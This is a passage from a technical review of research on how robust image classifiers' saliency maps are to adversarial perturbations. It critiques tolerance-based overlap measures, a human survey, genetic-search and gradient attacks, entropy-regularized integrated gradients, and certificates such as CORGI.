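and then compute rho or tau from the smoothed maps. On all four of the smaller image collections they tested, smoothing raised both correlations under the top-k attack. In the eight-pixel row, averaging each pixel with its immediate neighbours raises rho from 0.76 to 0.98 for the reshuffled map. It also raises rho from 0.10 to 0.43 for the moved map, so a rise after smoothing does not by itself show that a change was local.

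### Spreading out the top pixels

Kamath and colleagues see a second problem when a map's top pixels are all clustered in one part of the image, because a small change there can affect most of them. To spread the pixels out, they take the highest-scoring pixel, rule out the rest of the window around it, take the highest-scoring pixel that remains, and continue until they have $k$ pixels. They then compute the intersection, precision and recall for these sets.

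The choice of measure affects how severe the damage appears. For one photograph of a flower, the integrated-gradients map had a top-1,000 intersection of 0.14 after the top-k attack.

| Pixels compared | No tolerance | Recall, one pixel | Recall, two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 spread-out pixels | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Tolerance alone raises the overlap to 0.40. The rest of the rise to 0.95 comes from spreading out the pixels, which also makes a high score much easier to get by chance. If two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels were scattered at random over the image's 16,384 pixels, a two-pixel tolerance would give a recall of about 79%. With 5 by 5 windows, one of the two sizes Kamath and colleagues illustrate, the spread-out pixels take up at least about 9,000 pixels of space, more than half of the image. Many of them must therefore lie in places the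 original map hardly highlighted.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a tolerance can only raise the overlap, so a higher figure should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. This chance level has no simple formula like $k/n$ because it depends on how the pixels are arranged. On a 227-pixel-wide ImageNet image with $k=1{,}000$ and a tolerance of three, it is about 62% if the original top pixels are scattered at random, but about 3% if they form a compact square. Kamath and colleagues do not report chance levels, but a researcher could estimate them by comparing each map with the map of a different image.

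### Noise against attack

Kamath and colleagues claim that noise can be as strong as existing attacks, and refer to an appendix for support. The appendix compares noise drawn separately for each image with a single noise pattern added to every image, but it contains no optimised attack. On handwritten digits, the shared pattern lowered the top-100 intersection to 59%, compared with 75% for separate noise. On flowers, the shared pattern did less damage, with an intersection of 93% compared with 82% for separate noise.

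Their illustration in that appendix also raises a doubt about the new measures. They say one digit's map looks more different after the shared noise than after separate noise, yet the one-pixel measure gives the shared-noise map a perfect 1.0 and the other map 0.99.

The key comparison is in a later appendix. The table gives results for integrated gradients on ordinarily trained networks, with a tolerance of three pixels for ImageNet, two for flowers, and one for clothing and digits. The last column gives recall for the spread-out pixels at the same tolerances.

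| Images | Perturbation | Intersection | Precision | Recall | Spread-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Top-k attack | 5% | 32% | 28% | 73% |
| | Mass-centre attack | 9% | 21% | 40% | 72% |
| | Noise | 31% | 85% | 85% | 87% |
| Flowers | Top-k attack | 18% | 51% | 41% | 95% |
| | Mass-centre attack | 42% | 67% | 72% | 94% |
| | Noise | 82% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Clothing | Top-k attack | 38% | 94% | 91% | 84% |
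| | Mass-centre attack | 56% | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| | Noise | 54% | 95% | 94% | 83% |
| Digits | Top-k attack | 46% | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| | Mass-centre attack | 58% | 96% | 71% | 62% |
| | Noise | 74% | 98% | 88% | 68% |

Noise lowered the ordinary intersection more than an optimised attack in only one case, the mass-centre attack on clothing, and by only two points. Kamath and colleagues also tested networks with adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM, and on these networks noise always did less damage than either attack.

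The ImageNet rows come from SqueezeNet, the network used in the 2017 experiments, and they strengthen the conclusion drawn then. The top-k attack lowers ordinary intersection by only 26 percentage points more than noise does, because noise already removes most of the overlap. With the tolerance, noise leaves 85%, and the gap grows to 53 points for precision and 56 for recall. Most of the pixels that noise displaced had a new top pixel within three pixels, but most of those that the attack displaced did not.

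The results for clothing support the critics much better. The attack leaves more than 90% of the top pixels within one pixel of each other, only slightly less than noise does. But the images are only 28 pixels wide, and two random sets of 100 pixels would score about 71% with this tolerance. For digits, the conclusion depends on the measure. Kamath and colleagues emphasise that precision is above 90%, but recall is 62%, so more than a third of the new top pixels were not within one pixel of any original one.

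Combining tolerance with spread-out pixels removes nearly all of the difference between the top-k attack and noise on flowers. The attack scores 95% and noise 97%, although their ordinary intersections are 18% and 82%. Because the combined scores are so close, the measure is of little use for comparing attacks, however well it describes some maps.

### The noise test on ResNet-50

Kamath and colleagues also added random sign noise to about 500 ImageNet images and computed maps from two versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and one adversarially. The six methods they tested included image × gradient, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value; GradSHAP, which averages gradients over random baselines and path points; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. They measured recall with a tolerance of three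 pixels.

| Method | Ordinary, intersection | Ordinary, recall | Adversarial, intersection | Adversarial, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 38% | 79% | 17% | 72% |
| Image × gradient | 33% | 78% | 17% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 71% | 19% | 73% |
| GradSHAP | 23% | 65% | 17% | 73% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 76% | 56% | 97% |
| LRP | 10% | 25% | 24% | 41% |

For integrated gradients with ordinary training, noise left 26% of the top 1,000 pixels in place, but 71% of the new top pixels were within three pixels of an original one. LRP was the only method for which this second figure was below 50% on both networks, so its maps probably changed in more than fine detail.

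Adversarial training lowered the intersection for four methods and raised it for DeepLIFT and LRP. In the abstract of the version published at AAAI in March 2024, Kamath and colleagues write that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets. Adversarial training did better on their own measure, with recall rising for four of the six methods.

The sparse maps of adversarially trained networks may explain the difference, since they can leave many near-ties at the bottom of the top 1,000.

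This test also used only noise, whereas adversarial training is meant to resist optimised perturbations. Wang and colleagues had found that maps were much more stable under the top-k attack in an adversarially trained ImageNet network than in an ordinary one. Mehrpanah and colleagues later searched for perturbations that turn the map, treated as a vector, through the largest angle $\alpha$. Their sensitivity score is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$ minus a penalty for changing the network's output, and lower is better. On a ResNet-50 trained on ten ImageNet classes, the score was 0.61 with ordinary training and 0.21 with adversarial training. The advantage of adversarial training can therefore persist on full-size photographs when the perturbation is an attack, at least by these measures.

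### An attack on the tolerant measure

The attacks in these tests were not designed to lower precision or recall, so an attacker might be able to lower both further than the results show. Kamath and colleagues tried to correct this by replacing the top-k objective in the 2017 attack with one-pixel precision. To their surprise, the new attack did less damage than the original, measured by either intersection or precision. They conclude that attacks on such measures may need fundamentally different ideas.

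This result reflects how well the search worked, not how robust the maps are. An attacker could run both attacks and keep whichever image had the lower precision, which would never be worse than using the original attack alone. Like the ordinary intersection, precision has no useful gradient, and Kamath and colleagues do not say what differentiable quantity they optimised instead.

One candidate would be the total share of importance held by $N_w(S)$, the original top pixels and their surroundings. Lowering it would push importance out of the whole region. If the top pixels are scattered, however, the region may cover most of the image, leaving few pixels outside it to which importance could move.

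The mass-centre attack's objective already depends on position. On ImageNet, the attack lowered three-pixel precision to 21%, compared with 32% for the top-k attack, although recall was higher under the mass-centre attack. So an attack designed to move importance over a distance can do more damage by a tolerant measure than one designed to reorder pixels.

### What people saw

To find out whether the tolerant measures match human judgement, Kamath and colleagues showed people flower photographs with two integrated-gradients maps each. One map came from the original image and the other from an attacked or noisy version, and the participants did not know which was which. With the original map as A, the possible answers were:

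1. Both maps explain the image well and are similar.
2. Both explain it well but are dissimilar.
3. Only A explains it well, and B is different.
4. Only B explains it well, and A is different.
5. Neither explains it well.

The main result is that 70% agreed with three-pixel precision and 30% with top-k intersection. Kamath and colleagues counted answers 1, 2 and 4 as agreement with precision and only answer 3 as agreement with intersection. But people who gave answer 2 or 4 said the maps were different. Only answer 1 supports the claim that an attack had left the map looking much the same, and the paper does not report its share separately.

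For one photograph, precision for the original and attacked maps was 88%. More than half of the people counted as agreeing with precision preferred the attacked map, so they had seen a difference between the two. Their preference shows that an attack doesn't always make a map look worse, but it doesn't show that the maps looked alike.

The grouping also favours precision by chance. Someone picking at random among the first four answers would agree with precision 75% of the time, more than the headline figure of 70%.

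| Perturbation | Agreed with precision | Agreed with intersection | Measured intersection | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack | 70% | 30% | 34% | 93% |
| Top-k attack | 81% | 19% | 8% | 52% |
| Noise | 94% | 6% | 36% | 80% |

Agreement was lowest where precision was highest, the opposite of what would be expected if people's answers followed precision. The survey was also probably small. Kamath and colleagues do not give the number of respondents, but the percentages, 70.37 and 29.63, match 19 and 8 out of 27 answers. With 27 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the headline figure of 70.37% runs from about 52% to 84%.

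The result for noise is more convincing, because 94% is well above what random answers would produce. It also fits the 2017 remark that noise left the general shape of the maps intact. A better survey would report each answer separately and include pairs of identical maps, to show how often people see differences that are not there.

Not all researchers who make claims about human perception favour tolerance. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, use top-k intersection to represent what people perceive, because people can take in only a few important features. They compare two altered saliency maps with the original. The one closer to the original in numerical distance shares only 36% of its top 50 pixels, while the other shares 92%. This is a good argument against numerical distance, but they did not ask people which map looked more different.

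*Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) compared ten common measures of similarity between maps with people's judgments and found a large gap between every measure and human perception. These maps showed where viewers look in a picture, not what a classifier uses. The worst measure predicted the order of the maps correctly only 42.9% of the time. Kamath and colleagues are therefore right to question whether intersection matches what people see, but any measure that replaces it also needs to be tested against people's judgments.

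### What a tolerance can hide

A shift of a few pixels can matter. On a traffic sign 32 pixels wide, the strokes that distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80 may be only two or three pixels wide, so a one-pixel tolerance could fail to separate importance on the edge of a stroke from importance just outside it. A three-pixel tolerance would use a window more than a fifth as wide as the image. For tabular data, such a tolerance makes no sense, because age and income are not interchangeable just because their columns are adjacent.

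The tolerance also creates a sharp cutoff. With a tolerance of three pixels, a move of three pixels is not penalized, while a move of four is penalized as much as a move across the whole image. The earth mover's distance avoids this by measuring the least total movement needed to turn one map into the other, with each amount of importance multiplied by the distance it travels. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) recommends including spatial distance in this way because the penalty then grows gradually with the size of the error.

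The centre-of-mass shift, which Ghorbani and colleagues used in 2017, also grows with the distance importance moves, and it separated the mass-centre attack from noise. The complaint that the usual measures ignore position therefore applies to intersection and rank correlation, but not to all of the 2017 evidence. However, the shift can be zero even when importance moves, if it spreads evenly to both sides of the centre. In the earlier example, where the middle of five pixels fell from first place to last, the shift is zero but the earth mover's distance is 1.36 pixels.

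Mehrpanah and colleagues cite the critique as a reason not to rely on a single measure, or on several that are closely correlated. In their own tests, replacing a trained ResNet-50's ReLUs with a smoother function reduced the sensitivity of its maps to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, chance level for ten classes. They therefore report accuracy alongside robustness. Their measure of the angle between maps also does not allow for position. If a map consisted of isolated bright pixels and each moved by one place, the angle would be 90 degrees.

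### Judging robustness without adversarial inputs

*Rethinking Robustness*, the 2025 paper with a similar title, accepts the point about noise but objects to something else: how researchers choose the altered images. A small change to the pixels can greatly change the network's internal response even when the label stays the same. The map may then be right to change, and blaming the attribution method would be a mistake. *Rethinking Robustness* therefore counts two images as similar only if the score of the predicted class is also close:

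$$|S_c(x)-S_c(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\qquad \|x-\tilde x\|_2\le\rho .$$

Its robustness score is the average Euclidean distance between the original map and the maps of such images, so a lower score is better. A generative adversarial network (GAN), trained separately for each test image, produces these images. One part of a GAN generates images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, which here are about 1,500 copies of the test image. Training took 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

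The experiments covered handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with a well-trained and a badly trained network for each. The new score ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks in each pair, while an older sensitivity measure did not. On CIFAR-10, for example, the older measure ranked integrated gradients last for the good network (83.9% accuracy) and fourth for the bad one (56.9%). *Rethinking Robustness* interprets the new score's consistency as a sign that it tests the attribution method rather than the network.

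Differences in the scale of the scores might explain the constant order more simply. Euclidean distance depends on the size of the scores, and the paper does not describe any normalisation. A method whose scores were all ten times smaller would therefore appear ten times as robust, on good and bad networks alike. Repeating the test with normalised maps or rank correlation would show whether scale alone explains the order.

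The images may not be as similar as the definition requires, either. The experiments allow the class score to change by 5, which can cut the odds of the predicted class over another class by a factor of 148 if the other class's score stays the same. The printed training loss also conflicts with the definition. It is zero when the class score has fallen by at least $\delta$ and largest when the score has not fallen, so it pushes the images' scores away from the original instead of keeping them close.

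Even with these problems fixed, the proposal would measure something different from the 2017 attack. An average over generated images describes how much a map varies among typical neighbours, which matters to a user who faces no attacker. It doesn't limit how much damage an attacker could do, because a few very damaging perturbations would hardly affect the average. A mathematical bound could provide that limit, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* derives one for its own kind of map under small perturbations. But the bound depends on how fast the network's output and gradient can change, and these rates are generally intractable to compute for deep networks.

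The objection about the class score applies to the 2017 attack, which preserves only the predicted label. But an attacker can avoid the objection by keeping the search and adding the penalty on output changes that Dombrowski and colleagues used in 2019. Their attack changed maps drastically while hardly changing the network's outputs.

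## How close known attacks come to the worst case, 2022 to 2026

An attack cannot establish the worst case. If a search finds a perturbation that moves a map by some amount, the largest possible move within the budget is at least that big, but a better search might find a much bigger one. A certificate limits the damage from the other side. It is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the map by more than a stated amount. If $D^*$ is the largest possible change, then

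$$D_{\text{attack}}\le D^*\le D_{\text{certificate}}.$$

Attacks and certificates also bound the budget an attacker needs. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the smallest budget at which some perturbation pushes a pixel out of the top k. An attack that succeeds with a budget of 4 shows that $\epsilon^*$ is at most 4, and a certificate for a budget of 1 shows that it is at least 1. When the two bounds are far apart, either the attack is weak or the certificate is loose, and we can't tell which from the bounds alone.

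### A search that needs no derivatives

Most of the attacks described so far use second derivatives, which for a ReLU network are computed on a smoothed substitute. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a genetic algorithm, which needs only the label and saliency map of each image it tries.

1. Make 1,000 randomly altered copies of the image, all within the budget.
2. Score each copy by how much its map differs from the original map, and make the score negative if the label has changed.
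3. Pick parents at random, favouring copies with high scores.
4. Combine each pair of parents by exchanging a random half of their pixels.
5. Alter some of the children's pixels at random, without leaving the budget.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 up to 500 times.

In step 2, the difference between the two maps is usually the reciprocal of their Pearson correlation. Huang and colleagues preferred this measure after comparing it with squared error and structural similarity. They treat it as never negative, so the search favours maps uncorrelated with the original over maps that reverse it. They did not optimise or report a rank measure.

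A full run of the search computes about 500,000 maps per image, compared with 300 derivative evaluations for the 2017 attack on the simple gradient. But the search works on maps that an attacker can't easily differentiate, such as those from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and SHAP, which averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the others. Huang and colleagues found that such maps also change under small perturbations.

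The test compared the search with plain random sampling, using 500,000 samples for each. The table gives the largest Euclidean distance between the original map and an altered one, averaged over 100 images. CelebA is a collection of face photographs.

| Images | Genetic search | Random sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36.1 | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 328.1 | 38.5 | 8.5 |
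| CelebA | 192.2 | 11.3 | 17.0 |

The ratio is lowest for the digits, which are the smallest images. This fits the earlier argument that an optimised perturbation beats noise by more when images have more pixels, but the networks and budgets also differed. As per-pixel limits, the budgets would be 76.5 for digits, 7.65 for CIFAR-10 and 12.75 for faces.

Random sampling is a weak baseline in so many dimensions. A comparison with the gradient-based attack, on the same images and with the same measure, would better show how close the search comes to the worst case. Huang and colleagues show that the search levels off after about 300 iterations, but this can happen far from the worst perturbation.

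### When the typical case looks safe

Huang and colleagues also estimate how often random noise disrupts a map. They draw the noise uniformly from within the perturbation budget and count a map as disrupted if the label stays the same but its correlation with the original map falls below 0.4.

Random perturbations that scramble a saliency map's feature ranking are often so rare that estimating their probability by counting cases would take too long. Subset simulation, a method engineers developed for rare failures, needs fewer samples. It sets a series of thresholds so that about a tenth of the samples that pass one also pass the next. After each stage, a random walk from the samples that passed produces new ones. The probability of passing five such stages is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000, but the probability of passing each stage is easy to estimate. On ten digit images, this method took 15,000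 samples, while plain counting would have needed about 11 million for the same precision.

The next table compares the two estimates for networks with different training.

| Images | Training | Lowest correlation found | Chance of a correlation below 0.4 under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| | Curvature penalty | 0.17 | $6\times10^{-10}$ |
| | Adversarial | 0.21 | $4\times10^{-13}$ |
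| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.02 | $8\times10^{-9}$ |
| | Curvature penalty | 0.08 | $8\times10^{-44}$ |
| | Adversarial | 0.25 | about $4\times10^{-44}$ |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 0.08 | $4\times10^{-10}$ |
| | Curvature penalty | 0.09 | about $4\times10^{-44}$ |
| | Adversarial | 0.55 | about $4\times10^{-44}$ |

The probabilities come from averages of logarithms over 100 images, and the simulation stops at $4\times10^{-44}$. On the face images, the curvature penalty made serious disruption by noise more than $10^{33}$ times rarer, so a test with noise alone would have made this defence look nearly perfect. But the genetic search still found perturbations that left almost no correlation, 0.09 compared with 0.08 for ordinary training.

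These tiny probabilities can be consistent with the 2017 result that random-sign noise pushed more than 70% of the top 1,000 pixels out of that group. A few large scores dominate Pearson correlation, so it can stay high while many pixels change rank. Uniform noise is also typically only about 58% as long as random-sign noise with the same budget.

On 100 images of digits, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were the most robust methods by both estimates. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients, and gradient times input were among the least robust. Integrated gradients therefore keeps its advantage even when the attacker does not use derivatives, at least on these small images.

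### Perturbations aimed at a different map

Newer versions of integrated gradients change the path or how the method distributes importance. The intermediate images on the straight path are dimmed copies that look unlike natural photographs. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* replaces this path with a curve through images that a variational autoencoder can produce. This network compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The curve is the one along which the rebuilt image changes least in total. The classifier is trained on rebuilt images.

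The paper restates the top-k attack, but its experiments use only the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues. The experiments measure damage by structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two maps and is 1 if the maps are identical. The ranges cover three networks.

| Images | Integrated gradients | Smoothed integrated gradients | Manifold method |
|---|---|---|---|
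| Pets | 0.36–0.48 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Flowers | 0.35–0.41 | 0.52–0.63 | 0.71–0.86 |

The perturbations were designed against ordinary integrated gradients, so only the first column comes from a direct attack. The other columns show how well the damage transfers. A method that follows a different path would probably do well in such a test even if it were just as easy to attack directly. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* warns that new attacks could exploit weaknesses it has not addressed.

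A direct attack would need a lot of computation, because finding the path takes up to 300 rounds of optimisation for each image, and the attacker would have to differentiate through them or compute a new path for every candidate. This protects against a casual attacker but does not limit the damage an attack could do.

### Entropy-regularized integrated gradients

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports a direct attack on a new method, ERIG. At step $k$ of the path from the baseline to the image, the network's output changes by $\delta f^{(k)}$. ERIG divides this change among the pixels:

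$$a_i=\sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)},\qquad w_i^{(k)}=\frac{\exp\big((g_i^{(k)})^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((g_j^{(k)})^2/\tau\big)} .$$

Here $g_i^{(k)}$ is the gradient at pixel $i$. The weights add up to 1 at every step, and a higher temperature $\tau$ makes them more even. Most experiments use $\tau = 3$. The closest earlier method, IDGI (important direction gradient integration), makes the weights proportional to the squared gradients.

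The attack minimises the cosine similarity between the original and altered maps. It takes 100 signed steps from each of three random starting points and keeps the worst result for each image. If the label ends up changed, the attack shrinks the perturbation until the original label returns. It can change each value by up to 0.1, or 25.5 brightness levels if the images run from 0 to 1.

Three of the six ImageNet networks (ViT-Base, EVA-02 and DeiT3) are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. The table gives medians over the test images for two measures, and lower is better for both. "Distance" is the Euclidean distance between the maps, and "relative" is the relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the image.

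| Network | IG distance | IDGI distance | ERIG distance | IG relative | IDGI relative | ERIG relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 2.04 | 0.0334 | 0.00013 | 117.3 | 65.5 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet | 1.27 | 0.0254 | 0.00090 | 65.0 | 77.8 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 1.76 | 0.0092 | 0.00091 | 40.6 | 39.7 | 11.1 |
| ViT-Base | 1.29 | 0.0369 | 0.00032 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 4.4 |
| EVA-02 | 1.17 | 0.0295 | 0.00023 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 4.1 |
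| DeiT3 | 1.39 | 0.0329 | 0.00014 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 1.9 |

Integrated gradients (IG) maps were about as easy to disrupt on the transformers as on the other networks.

The paper claims that ERIG is about 90 times as stable as the next-best method on average. This figure combines the two measures in the table with a third, the distance between the maps divided by the length of the perturbation. The two measures based on raw distance have the scale problem described earlier, since smaller scores alone make a method look more stable. The relative measure alone still shows a large improvement in the size of the change, about 22-fold on average, ranging from 3.6-fold on MobileNetV4 to 63-fold on ResNet101.

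### A small change can still reverse the ranking

None of the three measures compares rankings, and neither does the attack's objective. This matters especially for ERIG, because evening out the weights makes changes smaller without making the order more stable. Suppose an image has two pixels with squared gradients of 0.02 and 0.01, and a perturbation swaps them. On a path with a single step, the normalised maps are:

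| Method | Before | After | Change relative to the map's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 | 63% |
| ERIG, $\tau=3$ | 0.5008, 0.4992 | 0.4992, 0.5008 | 0.3% |

ERIG looks about 190 times as stable, yet the ranking reverses completely under both methods.

The exponential function always increases, so at any one point on the path, ERIG's weights rank the pixels as their squared gradients do, whatever the temperature. The full map sums over many points, so its order can differ from IDGI's. But once the temperature is high, raising it further shrinks the gaps between scores and the changes in them by about the same factor. The paper proves an upper bound, proportional to $1/\tau$, on the part of the change due to shifting weights. This bound limits the size of that part but doesn't protect the pixel ranking to a comparable degree.

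Real ERIG maps may not be as even as this example. Their scores had an entropy of 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.997 to 0.998 for integrated gradients, and lower entropy means a more concentrated map. This is evidence that near-uniformity doesn't fully explain ERIG's stability. Top-k intersection and Kendall's tau for the same altered images would show whether the feature ranking was stable too.

The attack may also have been far from the worst case. Dividing the median distance by the median distance per unit of perturbation suggests that the perturbations against integrated gradients were only about two thirds as long as the budget allowed. On ViT-Base, the attack moved ERIG maps by 0.00032, only slightly more than the 0.00030 reported for the worst of 50 random perturbations. The search could have missed directions that would have changed the maps more, or few such directions may exist.

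### Methods that the attack left out

The attack did not cover Guided Integrated Gradients, which builds its path step by step, moving pixels with small gradients first. A tiny change to the image can alter which pixels the method selects at a step, so the map can jump. The derivative that an attack would follow doesn't capture these jumps. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes a gradient-based search for the worst case as ill-posed for this method.

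This makes Guided Integrated Gradients hard to test without making it safe. If anything, jumps are a reason to expect large changes from small perturbations. In the paper's own test with random noise, the method had a higher relative change than ordinary integrated gradients on four of the six networks. A genetic search could attack it directly because the search needs no derivative, although the sequential path would make every map slow to compute.

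The paper also left out Blur Integrated Gradients, which follows a path from a blurred image to a sharp one, because the attack would have required too much computation.

### A certificate for the top k

Gu and colleagues developed a certificate called CORGI alongside their version of the top-k attack. The certificate guarantees that the same $k$ positions stay in the top $k$ of a class activation map, though their order may change.

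1. Compute the original map and note its top $k$ positions.
2. Choose a budget $\delta$. An existing tool, CNN-Cert, gives a lower and an upper limit for every activation in the last convolutional layer, valid for all images within the budget.
3. Turn these into limits for each score in the map. The score is a weighted sum of activations, so its lower limit uses the lower limit of each activation with a positive weight and the upper limit of each one with a negative weight. The score's upper limit does the reverse.
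4. Compare the smallest lower limit in the top $k$ with the largest upper limit outside it. If the first is at least as large as the second, the budget is certified.
5. Repeat with larger or smaller budgets to find the largest one that passes.

Suppose a position has one activation between 3 and 4 with a weight of 2, and another between 1 and 2 with a weight of −1. Its score is at least 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 and at most 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. If no other position can score above 4, this one stays at the top.

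The test can fail even when the ranking is safe, because it treats every score separately. If the runner-up could score between 3 and 5, the budget would not pass, since the leader's lowest possible score, 4, is less than 5. But the two scores might rise and fall together, so that the leader always stays ahead. Gu and colleagues propose a second certificate that uses the difference between two scores, much like the condition behind R2ET. They did not test it because the available estimates of how fast such a difference can change were either very loose or very slow to compute.

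The published listing of the budget search has its two branches swapped. For an image that is safe only at small budgets, the listed search would end at the maximum budget of 1 and certify the image at that budget. Gu and colleagues report small budgets, which shows that the search they ran had the branches in the correct order.

### The certified budgets are very small

Gu and colleagues tested CORGI on 48-by-48-pixel images of traffic signs, using a network with four small convolutional layers and $k=15$. For one "no entry" sign, the certified budget was 0.0009 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 0.23 brightness levels. Their attack displaced one of the top 15 positions with a budget of 0.5 levels and 12 with a budget of 18 levels.

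The smallest harmful budget for this image therefore lies between 0.23 and 0.5 levels, and the upper bound is just over twice the lower. For 100 images from each class, the median ratio of the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded to the certified budget was 4.7 for "priority road" signs and 5.0 for "no entry" signs. These medians exclude nine images with ratios of 20 or more.

This is good evidence that the attack is fairly close to the worst case in how soon it can push out the first pixel. It is weak evidence of how many pixels an attacker could push out with a budget of 8, because the certificate covers only the case in which all 15 stay. Once one pixel can leave, the certificate puts no limit on how many others can.

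Gu and colleagues loosen the guarantee by letting the original top $k$ features fall anywhere in the top $k_2$, where $k_2 > k$. Making $k_2$ slightly larger than $k$ raised the certified budget considerably, but the gain levelled off as $k_2$ grew further. The certified budget and the budget the attack needed both rose with the gap between the scores ranked $k$ and $k+1$, which is consistent with the earlier point that near-ties make the edge of the top $k$ fragile.

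CORGI does not guarantee that the label stays the same. A user who wants guarantees for both the label and the map has to take the smaller of the two certified budgets, which was almost always the map's. Each image took about a minute even for this small network, and Gu and colleagues say the method does not yet scale to the networks that real vehicles use.

An earlier certificate, by Levine, Singla and Feizi in 2019, also covers the top $k$ features. According to Gu and colleagues, it applies to a modified form of SmoothGrad, so it protects the averaged map but not the simple gradient.

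### An upper bound that relies on a linear approximation

In 2023, Wang and Kong bounded how much a perturbation can change a map. They assumed the map changes linearly with the image within the budget, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixels. When the Euclidean length of $\delta$ is limited, the largest possible change follows from $J$ as it did from the Hessian for simple gradients.

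A per-pixel budget makes the exact maximum much harder to find, because the attacker can choose the sign of every pixel separately. Wang and Kong use the upper limit

$$\|a(x+\delta)-a(x)\|_2\le\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}|P_{ij}|},\qquad P=J^\top J ,$$

which pretends that every pair of pixels can contribute with the most harmful sign. If this limit, $T$, is smaller than the length of the original map, the angle $\theta$ between the two maps satisfies $\sin\theta\le T/\|a(x)\|_2$.

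The table compares the bound with the top-k attack on integrated gradients for six kinds of robust training and gives the range of average angles.

| Images | Budget | Angle under attack | Upper limit on the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12.75 | 11–18° | 26–64° |
| Clothing | 12.75 | 9–19° | 44–55° |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.5 | 22–31° | 35–45° |

For CIFAR-10, the limit on Euclidean distance was 1.9 to 2.4 times the distance the attack produced. The true gap may be narrower, because the attack figures are averages over 20 runs per image, not the worst of the 20, and the top-k attack does not try to maximise distance.

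But the bound relies on a linear approximation, so it isn't guaranteed to hold. In a separate test that limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, up to 6.2% of the attacked maps for digits and clothing moved further than the bound allowed. Wang and Kong then enlarged the bound by measuring how far the map actually moves when the input is perturbed in the direction that is worst under the linear approximation. The enlarged bound held for every attack they tried, but a perturbation in another direction could still exceed it because they checked only one.

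Even a true limit of 35 degrees would allow large changes in rank. In the earlier four-pixel example, the scores changed from 10, 3, 2 and 1 to 10, 1, 2 and 3. The two maps were only about 15 degrees apart, but Kendall's tau between them was zero.

### A certificate for cosine similarity

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, aim to remove the linear assumption. They average a saliency map over all images within a Euclidean distance $r$ of the original and argue for a guarantee in four steps.

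1. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ moves the centre of the ball by $\epsilon$.
2. If $\epsilon$ is less than $2r$, the old and new balls overlap, and the shared part contributes equally to both averages.
3. The averages can therefore differ only because of the parts that are not shared. If no single map is longer than $M$, the difference is at most $A=M\,V_U/V_S$, where $V_U$ is the volume that lies in only one of the balls and $V_S$ is the volume of one ball.
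4. A limit on the length of the difference gives a limit on the angle between the two averages.

If $h$ is the original average, their theorem states that the cosine similarity is at least

$$\frac{\|h\|_2}{\sqrt{\|h\|_2^2+A^2}} .$$

For integrated gradients on ImageNet, the reported guaranteed similarities are 0.17 to 0.30 for perturbations of length 0.5 to 2.0, on images scaled from 0 to 1. On digits, they are 0.30 to 0.64 for lengths of 0.5 and 1.0. Each ImageNet certificate took about 15 seconds to compute, and the method does not require a particular network architecture.

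However, the formula does not follow from the argument, because it gives the cosine when the difference is perpendicular to $h$, which is not the worst direction. Suppose $h$ has length 1 and $A$ is 0.6. A perpendicular difference leaves a cosine of 0.86, but one that also points partly against $h$ can lower it to 0.80. The correct limit is $\sqrt{1-A^2/\|h\|_2^2}$, the same relation that Wang and Kong used in 2023, and it applies only if $A$ is smaller than the length of $h$. If $A$ is larger, the second average could point the opposite way.

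A simple case contradicts the theorem as stated. Let $\epsilon$ equal $2r$, so that the two balls only touch. If the map gives all its importance to one pixel throughout the first ball and to a different pixel throughout the second, the cosine between the averages is 0, which is below the formula's lower bound of 0.45.

The two balls also overlap much less than a two-dimensional drawing suggests. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so even a small shift separates two balls almost completely. For digits, with the largest radius tested, 3.5, and a perturbation of length 0.5, the two balls share about 5% of their volume. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, they share practically none at every setting in the table, and two averages over separate regions can differ in any way that the maximum length $M$ allows.

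With the correct formula, the argument gives a useful guarantee only if the balls share more than half their volume. At a radius of 3.5, this requires a perturbation no longer than 0.17 for digits and 0.012 for ImageNet images.

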